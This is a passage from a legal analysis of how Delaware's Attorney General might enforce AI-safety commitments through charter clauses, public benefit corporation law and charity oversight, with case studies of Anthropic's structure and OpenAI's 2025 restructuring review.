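|---|---|---|---|
| What the Attorney General must prove | A clear and serious abuse of corporate powers that threatens the public | That the clause limits the company's powers, the model exceeds the threshold and the safeguards are missing | Nothing, if the company agrees |
| What the order would say | The charter is revoked and a receiver takes over | Stop this run, and start no other above the threshold until the safeguards exist | Pause the run, let outside experts assess the risk, and notify the Attorney General before the next run |
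| Weakest point | One breach, with no crime and no victims | Doubt about whether section 124(3) applies, and little effect once training ends | The company can refuse, or agree and then comply badly |

In a section 284 suit, the Attorney General would rely on the Decimo Club case, which the state won without proving a crime. The argument would be stronger if the company had used the safety clause to attract investors or customers. But the company would say that one training run is not the sustained misconduct that Marvel described. It could also cite the NRA ruling to argue that the judge should not end the company when an order to stop the run would be enough. That second argument is a good one, and revocation could even make things worse, since a buyer of the model would not automatically inherit the safety clause.

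An injunction fits the problem better because the Attorney General would not have to prove a pattern of abuse, and the order would only hold the company to a limit in its own charter. Section 124 deals with a lack of "capacity or power", so the company's best defense is probably that the clause regulates *how* it develops AI, which is an authorized business, and does not take away its power to do so. In the merger case, the court applied the section to a charter violation, which helps the Attorney General. But the Widener commentator had always understood the section to cover only *ultra vires* acts and doubted the court's reading, and a judge might too. Founders who want the state to be able to enforce a safety clause should write it as a limit on power, saying that "the corporation shall have no power to train" such a model.

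If the developer were training the model for the military, it could also cite section 122(12) of the Delaware Code, which gives every corporation the power to do any lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", whether or not the charter provides for it. The Attorney General would answer that the provision applies when the charter is silent and does not override an express prohibition. The wording could support either argument.

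The facts here are unusually convenient because the staff put their estimate in writing. A company that wanted to avoid trouble might not ask for an estimate, or might choose a method that gave a low one. If the charter left the estimate to the board, a judge would be reluctant to replace the board's estimate with another. A well-drafted clause would name an independent assessor to make the estimate.

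Timing may be the hardest problem. A training run might be over before the Attorney General hears about it, and in Marvel the court refused to enjoin a boycott that had already achieved its aim. Section 124 would not make the finished model invalid or take it away from the company. The clause covers training but not release, so an injunction based on it might not keep the model off the market. The Attorney General would need an early warning, probably from an employee, followed by a quick subpoena and a request for a preliminary injunction. To show irreparable injury, the state could argue that nobody can recall a model once someone has stolen or published its weights.

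Without the safety clause, the injunction claim would fail almost immediately. Under section 121(a), a corporation may do whatever is necessary or convenient for the purposes in its charter, so a company chartered for any lawful business may carry out any training run that no law forbids. The Attorney General would have to show that the run broke some other law, and whoever enforces that law could then probably seek an order directly. Breaking a promise made in a blog post or a published safety policy might be deceptive under the consumer-fraud law, but it would not take the company outside its powers.

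A negotiated decree could cover what the clause leaves out. The company might agree to secure the model's weights, delay release and pay for outside testing, even if a court could not have ordered all of this after a trial. If the parties put the terms in a consent judgment, the court could punish a breach as contempt. The $25,000 penalty for breaking a settlement would apply only if the agreement resolved a violation of the consumer-protection laws, and a developer could easily afford it. The Attorney General's office would need technical experts to check whether the company was complying.

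The company's willingness to sign would depend mostly on what it expected to happen in court. The Attorney General would do best to file one complaint asking for revocation or, alternatively, a narrower injunction against the training run. The judge could then grant the injunction quickly, and the company would still have a reason to negotiate over revocation.

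## What the Attorney General can do about a public benefit corporation

Every public benefit corporation makes a promise to the public in its charter, though usually a much vaguer one than a ban on training models above a stated level of risk. Delaware's PBC statute leaves it to stockholders to enforce that promise. The Attorney General must rely on powers that apply to any Delaware company, and none of them is well suited to enforcing such a promise.

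### What the statute requires

Delaware's legislature created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The state bar association's corporation-law section had designed it, according to *A Tall Order* (2026), a law professor's review of a book on PBCs. Most other states have a similar form, the benefit corporation, based on a model law by the nonprofit B Lab.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368, adds a few duties to ordinary corporation law. Under section 362, the charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduced negative effect, on someone other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, medical or technological, for example, and no official checks whether it is worthwhile. The company can also reword the benefit later. According to Willison (2026),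 a software developer who blogs about AI, the benefit in Anthropic's 2021 charter was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit".

Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit, but does not rank or weight them. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that heard its safety staff's objections to a new model, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably pass this test.

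Under the same section, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can still count as disinterested. The section also provides that, unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware corporations can excuse directors from paying damages for most other breaches, so a successful plaintiff would usually get a court order but no damages.

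Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted the benefit. It must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of success. The board picks both the objectives and the standards. Nobody outside the company has to check the statement, and the company need not publish it or send it to the Attorney General, unless its charter or bylaws require publication or an outside standard. *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* (McDonnell 2026) notes that many benefit corporations do little or nothing to comply with their reporting duties.

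### Who can sue over the balance

Under section 367, nobody can sue to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, stock worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%.

| Company | Value of 2% of the shares | Smallest stake that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
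| Listed, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Going public therefore makes a suit far easier to bring against a large company. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk 2026) cites a press estimate that the company is worth roughly $1.5 trillion. At that value, stockholders suing the day before the listing would have needed about $30 billion of stock. At the November 20 closing price of $88.91, reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), they needed 22,495 shares. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could 1,000 people with about $2,000 each.

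Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging, so an advocacy group can't wait for a bad decision and then buy stock to challenge it. McDonnell also considers a violation of the balancing duty "very, very hard" to prove. Most stockholders may not want to sue, since they gain financially when directors favor profit. Dana Brakman Reiser, a law professor, predicts that they would "simply sit back and enjoy the greater returns".

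The subchapter does not mention the Attorney General, and section 367 may bar the office from suing to enforce the balancing duty. The 2019 version of the section, reproduced in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided only that stockholders above the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit". An Attorney General could have argued that this did not affect the state's own powers. The current wording forbids any action to enforce the duty, including "any other type of action", unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. Read literally, that includes a suit by the state.

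The Attorney General could reply that a rule about how many shares a plaintiff must own is meant for investors. The Massachusetts General Court's *Benefit enforcement proceeding* is more explicit than Delaware's statute, and provides that "no person" may bring a claim over a benefit corporation's public benefit except through one special type of lawsuit. But Delaware's wording is still broad enough that an Attorney General would be unwise to file a claim alleging only that directors struck the wrong balance.

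The state could perhaps qualify to sue as an investor. A Delaware public pension fund that owned $2 million of a listed PBC's stock at the required time could sue like any other stockholder. But its trustees manage the money for retired public employees, who might be better off if the company put profit first.

### Three routes around section 367

Section 361 makes a PBC subject to the rest of the General Corporation Law except where the PBC subchapter sets additional or different requirements. The Attorney General can therefore still use section 284 to seek revocation of its charter. However, it is difficult to show that the company did more than balance competing interests badly.

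Suppose a PBC's stated benefit is the safe development of AI. Over five years it closes its safety team, stops testing its models and never sends stockholders the required statement, but it still advertises itself as a PBC. The Attorney General could compare the company to the Decimo Club, which lost its charter for operating as a different kind of company from the one it claimed to be. The missing statements would strengthen the case. Section 367 restricts only suits over the balancing duty, so it would not restrict a claim about the statements, and a judge can determine whether the company sent them without deciding how much safety is enough.

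Decimo is an imperfect comparison because the club had taken advantage of the easier tax and corporate rules for nonprofits, whereas a PBC pays tax like any other business. A PBC does get one legal advantage when it is sold. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the highest price for stockholders once a sale is inevitable, but PBC directors can weigh other interests and turn down a rich buyer they distrust. The Attorney General could argue that a sham PBC gets this freedom under false pretenses. Still, the people most directly harmed would be stockholders who missed a good price, and courts do not revoke charters over private losses. A judge might also decide that the whole case is really a balancing claim.

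An injunction against unauthorized business, which section 124(3) mentions, looks even harder to get. Section 362 does help the Attorney General's case by putting the public benefit in the charter's statement of business or purpose. But the benefit is a goal to promote, and most PBCs can also carry on any lawful business, so one that neglects its goal has not obviously exceeded its powers. An order to stop unauthorized business is also a poor way to make a company pursue a goal it has neglected. The argument is stronger if the benefit describes how the company must do its main work. Anthropic's stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, so the Attorney General could argue that the company has no authority to develop AI irresponsibly. A judge would then have to decide what "responsible" means, and would probably defer to the board.

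The consumer-fraud law is the most promising of the three. It does not depend on the balancing duty, so section 367 should not block a suit. Hacker (2016), in *"Profit, People, Planet" Perverted*, worries about sham benefit corporations that exploit customers willing to pay more for ethical products. A consumer-fraud suit could address that directly, and would work best against claims that an investigator can check. The crowdfunding company Kickstarter, for example, pledged 5% of its after-tax profits to arts groups and organizations fighting inequality when it became a Delaware PBC in 2015. If a company advertised such a pledge and secretly kept the money, the Attorney General would have a fairly simple case. But nobody can disprove a claim to be working for the long-term benefit of humanity. A false claim that appeared only in the report to stockholders might fall outside the law, which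 covers the sale and advertising of merchandise.

It is unclear whether any state's attorney general has tried any of these routes against a PBC. Hacker thought state attorneys general were unlikely to have any power over a benefit corporation's internal affairs, because these companies operate for profit and receive no special tax treatment.

### How a company stops being a PBC

A company can also give up its PBC status by amending its charter. Judging by its heading in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 once set special rules for this, covering "votes required" and appraisal rights, which let dissenting stockholders have their shares bought out at a price set by a court. The current section 363 only restricts mergers with nonprofits, so the ordinary procedure for charter amendments applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the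 outstanding voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more. A company can also become a PBC by majority vote.

The subchapter does not require a PBC to notify the Attorney General or get the office's consent before deleting its public benefit. A PBC that expected a suit for neglecting its benefit could therefore delete it first. That would not excuse earlier fraud, but it would make revocation look pointless, since the company would no longer be claiming to pursue a benefit it neglected.

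Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a duty to have a positive effect on society and the environment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is stricter than Delaware's rule. xAI dropped the status in May 2024 with little notice. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC, describes the state records that show the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Delaware's law never applied to xAI, but a Delaware company could make the same change just as quietly if a few people held most of its votes.

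### Should the Attorney General have an express power?

Hacker argues that the legislature should have attorneys general oversee the public benefit. A benefit corporation makes promises to people outside the company, but those people cannot sue and, unlike a charity's beneficiaries, have no official to act for them. Hacker quotes Leo Strine, the judge in the Massey case, who wrote that managers allowed to consider all interests without binding constraints are "freed of accountability to any". In *The viability of benefit corporations*, Nass also recommends audits and government oversight.

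Hacker's partial model is the United Kingdom's community interest company, a form of business for social purposes that has its own public regulator. The regulator decides at the start whether a company's activities would benefit the community, receives a yearly report, and can investigate the company and replace its directors. An "asset lock" keeps most of the company's property and profits for the community. The company also cannot simply turn itself into an ordinary business, a rule that would have stopped a change like xAI's. But the limits on paying profits to investors would probably drive away a company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing. Delaware could create a similar regulator without adopting the asset lock.

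Michael Dorff, who wrote *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation*, would wait before toughening the rules. He agrees that the present statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools" (quoted in Joo (2026), *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*), but he thinks the form has to become common first and that tougher rules now could scare off the companies it needs. McDonnell replies that scaring off some of them would be a good thing. Founders who really mean to give up some profit need a way to prove it to investors, employees and customers, and an unenforceable promise proves very little. If companies that care only about profit also adopt the form, it could lose its good reputation.

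McDonnell does not propose giving the job to the Attorney General, though, and his doubts about measurement count against it. He thinks that trying to define the balance between profit and mission more tightly is "probably hopeless", and that precise targets encourage companies to neglect whatever the targets leave out. He would rather give employees, customers and local communities a part in the company's decisions. Strine doubted that a court would second-guess directors who said they had considered other interests. An Attorney General suing under the present balancing duty would face the same reluctance.

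Another objection is political: an elected official with power to enforce "the long-term benefit of humanity" could use that power against a company whose products or opinions were unpopular. Limiting the power to matters a judge can check would meet much of this objection. The legislature could let the Attorney General sue a PBC that fails to report, reports falsely or breaks a specific commitment in its charter, and leave the general balancing of interests to the board. Such a law would do little about a company that had promised only to be responsible, but it would let founders make a more exact promise that the state could enforce.

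### Anthropic's position

Anthropic is now worth far more than the PBCs that listed before it, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems. OpenAI's PBC, which a nonprofit controls, accepted a specific duty on safety after the Attorney General reviewed its restructuring. The Attorney General had no similar opportunity to ask Anthropic for commitments, because no charity controls Anthropic and nothing in the PBC subchapter required it to consult the office before selling shares to the public.

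In place of a charity, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors, while the stockholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must approve the appointment and any removal. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

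The Attorney General probably cannot supervise the trust as a charity either, because it appears to be a purpose trust, not a charitable one. The sitting trustees choose new trustees. The trust also cannot bring a balancing suit alone, because it holds a single share with no economic rights, far below either threshold in section 367.

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If the board proposed an amendment dropping PBC status, those votes would be enough to approve it under Delaware's default rule, though Anthropic's charter may require more. The trust's best protection against such a change is its influence over the board.

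If Anthropic released a model that its own safety staff thought dangerous, the trust could try to replace directors, and stockholders with $2 million of shares could sue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. The stockholders would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The Attorney General could subpoena the company's test results and compare them with what it had told customers. If they differed, the office could bring a consumer-fraud case without proving anything about the balance between profit and humanity. Otherwise, it would have few grounds to sue unless the release broke a law. Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out much more information about Anthropic now that it is a public company, which would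 give investigators more statements to check.

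## Charity oversight and the review of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in 2015 as a charity, a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain. When the company planned in 2024 to take its business out of the nonprofit's control, Attorney General Kathy Jennings could respond on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries. Without suing, she won safety commitments that she could hardly have obtained from an ordinary company.

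### What the Attorney General can do for a charity's beneficiaries

The Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries because they are usually too indefinite a group to sue for themselves, as The ALI Adviser, a blog of the American Law Institute, explains. Delaware follows this rule. In *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc*, Wright (2026), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, cited the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) for the Attorney General's duty to protect the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. The case concerned a small foundation whose only director had died. The director's widow had given away about $80,000 in the foundation's name before she was elected to run it, and she asked the court to backdate her election to cover the gifts. The Attorney General accepted her as director but objected to the earlier date, and Wright recommended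 denying the request. Much of the office's charity work probably resembles this case more than the OpenAI review.

The authority extends to who controls a charity. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the parties disputed whether a single trustee or an executive committee should run the institute after Hughes's death. The institute conceded that the Attorney General could "see to the proper administration of a Delaware charitable corporation".

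The Attorney General's oversight also extends to sales of a charity's assets. In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), a corporation that held land in a charitable trust had agreed to sell some of it, and only the corporation and the buyers were parties to the case. The Delaware Supreme Court noted that the Attorney General is ordinarily a necessary party to any suit over the existence or administration of a charitable trust.

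If a charity's directors misuse its assets, sell them for too little or abandon its purpose, the Attorney General can ask the Court of Chancery to stop them. Directors have some freedom to choose how to pursue the mission, so the Attorney General cannot win just by preferring another plan. But the state does not have to prove the sustained misconduct that judges usually look for before revoking a charter. Section 367, which limits suits over how a PBC balances interests, does not protect a charity's directors.

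OpenAI's original plan was open to challenge on both purpose and price. It would have left the nonprofit running charitable projects in health care, education and science, which was not the purpose its founders had created it for. The nonprofit would also have given up control of one of the world's most valuable private companies, so Jennings could ask whether it was getting enough in return.

### Approval or the threat of a suit

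No Delaware statute appears to have required OpenAI to get the Attorney General's approval. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, attorneys general may review a charity's conversion into a business under a specific statute or under their general authority to protect the public. Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* lists no Delaware rule requiring a nonprofit to notify the Attorney General, or wait for a review, before selling its assets. Section 363 of the General Corporation Law restricts mergers between public benefit corporations (PBCs) and nonprofits, but OpenAI's plan converted a subsidiary LLC into a PBC without merging the nonprofit into anything.

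OpenAI has since said that both attorneys general "approved" the deal. Jennings's own document is a Statement of No Objection, which means her office would not oppose the deal given the listed commitments. Her leverage was that she might oppose it in court.

That threat was credible because her standing to represent the charity's beneficiaries was well established, so OpenAI could not have had her suit dismissed at the start for lack of standing. A suit would also have been expensive for OpenAI even if the company won. It was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars, and investors might not pay for shares in a new company that a judge could later undo. Fortune (2025) called her statement "a critical regulatory hurdle", which is accurate commercially, although the law did not require the statement.

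### Who else can enforce a charity's purpose

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, has tested whether a donor can do the same job. He sued OpenAI and its leaders in a federal court in California in August 2024. Three of his 26 original claims sought to recover money for the nonprofit. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those three because Musk had no standing, or legal right, to sue on the nonprofit's behalf.

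Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust survived longer because he sued as a donor to enforce the terms of his own gift. Gonzalez Rogers explained the law in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*. Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the California Supreme Court let people with a special interest in a charity sue as well, partly because leaving enforcement to one official had practical problems. A later court let a donor sue over a medical professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles, had failed to fill as the gift required. Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue too, even though his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries.

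The case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had broken the terms of Musk's gift. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted his lawyer as saying there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The ruling that donors can sue is therefore still one federal trial judge's reading of California law.

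A donor would probably do worse in Delaware. *Wier* also had a private plaintiff, whose standing the Hughes institute disputed. The opinion quotes a legal encyclopedia's rule that once a donor has given up all interest in a charitable fund, "neither he nor those claiming under him have any standing" over its use. Musk could reply that he attached conditions to his gift and so kept an interest in it.

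In the Delaware case *Pollock v. Peterson*, several other private plaintiffs claimed standing to enforce a trust that had founded a home for boys. The judge compared their case with an earlier one in which the Attorney General had refused to sue, so a refusal might strengthen a private plaintiff's position. But a ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission almost certainly cannot sue over it in Delaware, even though the mission is to benefit all of humanity.

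### The review

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her office hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) identifies the law firm as Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, which supported the state's fraud and consumer protection director, Owen Lefkon, in talks with OpenAI. Jennings's spokesman told the newspaper that the state does not often intervene at this level and that the usual cases involve nonprofit hospitals. The office needed outside help to value a stake in a company like OpenAI.

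She also worked with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. California law lets the state's Attorney General supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, as OpenAI does.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" and the nonprofit would become a shareholder with a charitable program. Within days, Jennings disclosed her review in a brief filed in Musk's case. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported the disclosure on January 2. According to the NZ Herald, she said her office had to determine whether the conversion was in the public interest and whether the price was fair. Musk's lawyers welcomed the investigation but told the judge that Delaware had already "dropped the regulatory ball", in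 the words of Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

Opposition grew in the spring, when former OpenAI employees and AI experts, including Nobel laureates, urged both attorneys general to block the plan (Konnath, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Workers, Nobel Laureates Back Musk OpenAI Fight*). Bonta declined to join Musk's suit but kept his own review open.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI would still turn the business into a PBC and remove the caps on investors' profits. Jennings and Bonta then spent months on the details. In early September they met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington and afterward sent a letter expressing "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025).

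Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed on a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on October 28, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake in OpenAI Group PBC worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion.

### The commitments

Jennings announced eight commitments, and the full Statement contains more. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose leaders include a former OpenAI employee and AI safety advocates, had opposed the original plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and matches most of Delaware's paragraphs to similar ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

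Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, so investors cannot put their own candidates on the board however many shares they buy. The Foundation can also remove directors. Stockholders can too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation's rights depend on a special class of shares, Class N, and under the California memorandum only the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up.

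Because the Foundation kept control of the business, the Attorney General can still influence it through charity oversight. The Foundation's directors must use their powers for its charitable mission, and Jennings can question whether they are doing so. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have had little say over the business, so charity oversight would have given her almost no influence over it.

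The PBC's mission must be identical to the Foundation's, and the PBC must carry it out using the principles in the "OpenAI Charter", which is a policy statement, not the company's certificate of incorporation. In it OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the adoption of this document "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain agreed that it was important but noted that the promise to stop and assist is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company more firmly.

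On safety and security issues, PBC directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is in the PBC's certificate and replaces the balancing that an ordinary PBC board would carry out on those issues. If directors are deciding whether to delay a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, they may not consider the revenue OpenAI would lose. They can weigh profit as usual when they set prices or decide how to lobby Congress, unless the decision also raises a safety issue.

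The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board and reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls develop and deploy models. It can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. According to the California memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the PBC will also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

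**An independent chair.** The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's, and so owes no duty to the PBC's stockholders. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the PBC's directors. Without that access, the chair might learn about a risky model only when it was ready to launch.

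**Separate directors.** Within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the PBC's board. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't. California's wording is slightly stricter because the second person must already have been a Foundation director, so OpenAI could not comply just by recruiting someone new.

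**Access to the company's work.** The Foundation can use the PBC's research, intellectual property, models and staff to advance its mission. Under the California memorandum, the PBC must provide free of charge what the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could presumably ask for engineers to help it examine a model and for tools to use in its charitable work.

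OpenAI must give Attorney General Jennings advance notice of significant governance changes. The California memorandum requires at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Notice gives an attorney general time to seek an injunction before a change takes effect, but it does not confer a power to veto the change.

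### Halting a release and halting training

The commitments are much clearer about releasing a model than about training one. The committee can review model development, and "mitigation measures" could include pausing a training run. But the strongest measure either state named is halting a release. OpenAI could argue that "up to and including" makes this the limit of the committee's power, and that the committee therefore cannot stop the company from training a model.

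The nonprofit's board adopted a resolution on September 15, 2024, that sets out the committee's authority in more detail and might settle the question. OpenAI had not published the resolution when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal in November 2025.

A model can be dangerous before its release, because someone could steal its weights or staff could give it access to the company's own systems. It is unclear whether "release" includes use inside the company.

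The Foundation has indirect ways to stop a training run. If the run raises a safety issue, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission when deciding that issue, and the Foundation could replace directors who ignored that duty. But this takes time, and the run might finish first.

### How the terms changed

The table compares the December 2024 plan with the terms Jennings announced and with the California memorandum. The figure for the Foundation's stake comes from OpenAI's announcement of the final deal.

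| Point | Original plan, December 2024 | Final plan, October 2025 | California memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The PBC runs itself, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The Foundation appoints and can remove PBC directors | Same, for as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares |
| Safety decisions | At most, directors balance the mission against profit | Directors consider only the mission | Same |
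| Halting a release | No power for the nonprofit | A Foundation committee can do it | Same, with a contract giving the committee an approval right |
| Foundation directors off the PBC board | No commitment | At least two within a year, including the committee chair | The chair and at least one other current director |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About $30 billion, according to press reports | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares | No figure, but Bonta relied on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit |
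| Notice to the Attorney General | None | Advance notice of significant governance changes | At least 21 days for four kinds of change |
| Reports and meetings | None | Terms similar to California's in the full Statement | Public reports every year, with senior PBC staff available to meet the office quarterly |
| Location | No commitment | Not among the announced terms | Headquarters stay in California, subject to the boards' duties |
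| Disputes | Not applicable | Not among the announced terms | Superior Court in San Francisco |

The attorneys general mostly stopped OpenAI from giving up safeguards it already had, although the fixed notice periods and regular meetings were new. Before 2025, the nonprofit controlled the management of the whole business and had a right to all profits above the investors' caps, and the Safety and Security Committee already existed.

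### How much the review caused

Jennings's office says that OpenAI dropped its original plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI likewise told Bonta in a letter on May 15, 2025, that its board had made that decision after discussions with both offices and with civic leaders (OpenAI, 2025). In its 2026 court filing, the company said that "substantial negotiations" with both offices had produced changes, including provisions confirming that the nonprofit remained in control.

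Neither Jennings nor OpenAI is a neutral source. Jennings has an incentive to impress voters, and OpenAI wanted a judge to believe that regulators had examined the deal thoroughly and that Musk should not reopen it. Still, OpenAI had argued that it needed to end the nonprofit's control to raise money, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report. Companies do not usually abandon such a position without strong outside pressure.

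Some of the pressure came from Musk's lawsuit. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion because it was "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But Fortune (2025) reported that she strongly indicated she would be inclined to block it if they had created one. She also offered an early trial. OpenAI announced its reversal two months later. The public campaign by former employees, scientists, unions and charities also mattered, at least by giving the attorneys general political support.

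OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge of appointing directors, since keeping hostile investors off the board protects existing management as well as the mission. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover attempt by Musk.

The May reversal therefore had several causes, and it is hard to measure how much the review contributed. The detailed safety terms are easier to attribute to the two attorneys general. Their documents list as conditions the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the requirement that the committee's chair not sit on the PBC's board, and the notice requirements. Musk wanted to stop the restructuring and was not negotiating details such as who should chair a committee. According to OpenAI's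 filing, he also didn't ask the court to block the revised deal before it closed. Without the attorneys general's reviews, OpenAI might have kept its committee voluntarily, but it could have weakened or abolished it later without telling either state.

Credit is harder to divide between Delaware and California. Delaware law governs the Foundation and its directors' duties, while California received formal notice of the deal and negotiated the more detailed published document. The two offices worked together, and OpenAI could not safely close the deal while either threatened to sue. Jennings would probably have had a harder time alone, especially against a company that could outspend her department many times over.

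### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), he likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation that will serve the company's interests. His group's earlier *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* made a similar argument, saying that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, and urged the two attorneys general to reject the plan.

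The nonprofit's board did fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, but he was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode showed that the board had the legal power to act against management but could not uphold its decision once employees and investors objected. The 2025 commitments do little to change the balance of power between the board and these groups.

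Not For Private Gain gives a more specific reason for doubt. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the deal closed. As PBC directors they must consider investors' interests on most issues, and as Foundation directors they must serve the mission, so they would be supervising themselves. Two separate directors are better than one but could easily be outvoted. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties, which might help conscientious people but is a weak safeguard against a conflict of interest. OpenAI can point to the rule that bars both boards from considering profit in safety decisions. If directors follow it, the overlap matters much less on the issues where a mistake would be most dangerous.

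The campaign also worries that investors could use a two-thirds vote to remove directors who they think care too much about the mission. This looks like a smaller problem for now because the Foundation holds 26% of the shares. If it opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor, assuming one vote per share. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would then choose the replacements. Removal will become easier if OpenAI issues many new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

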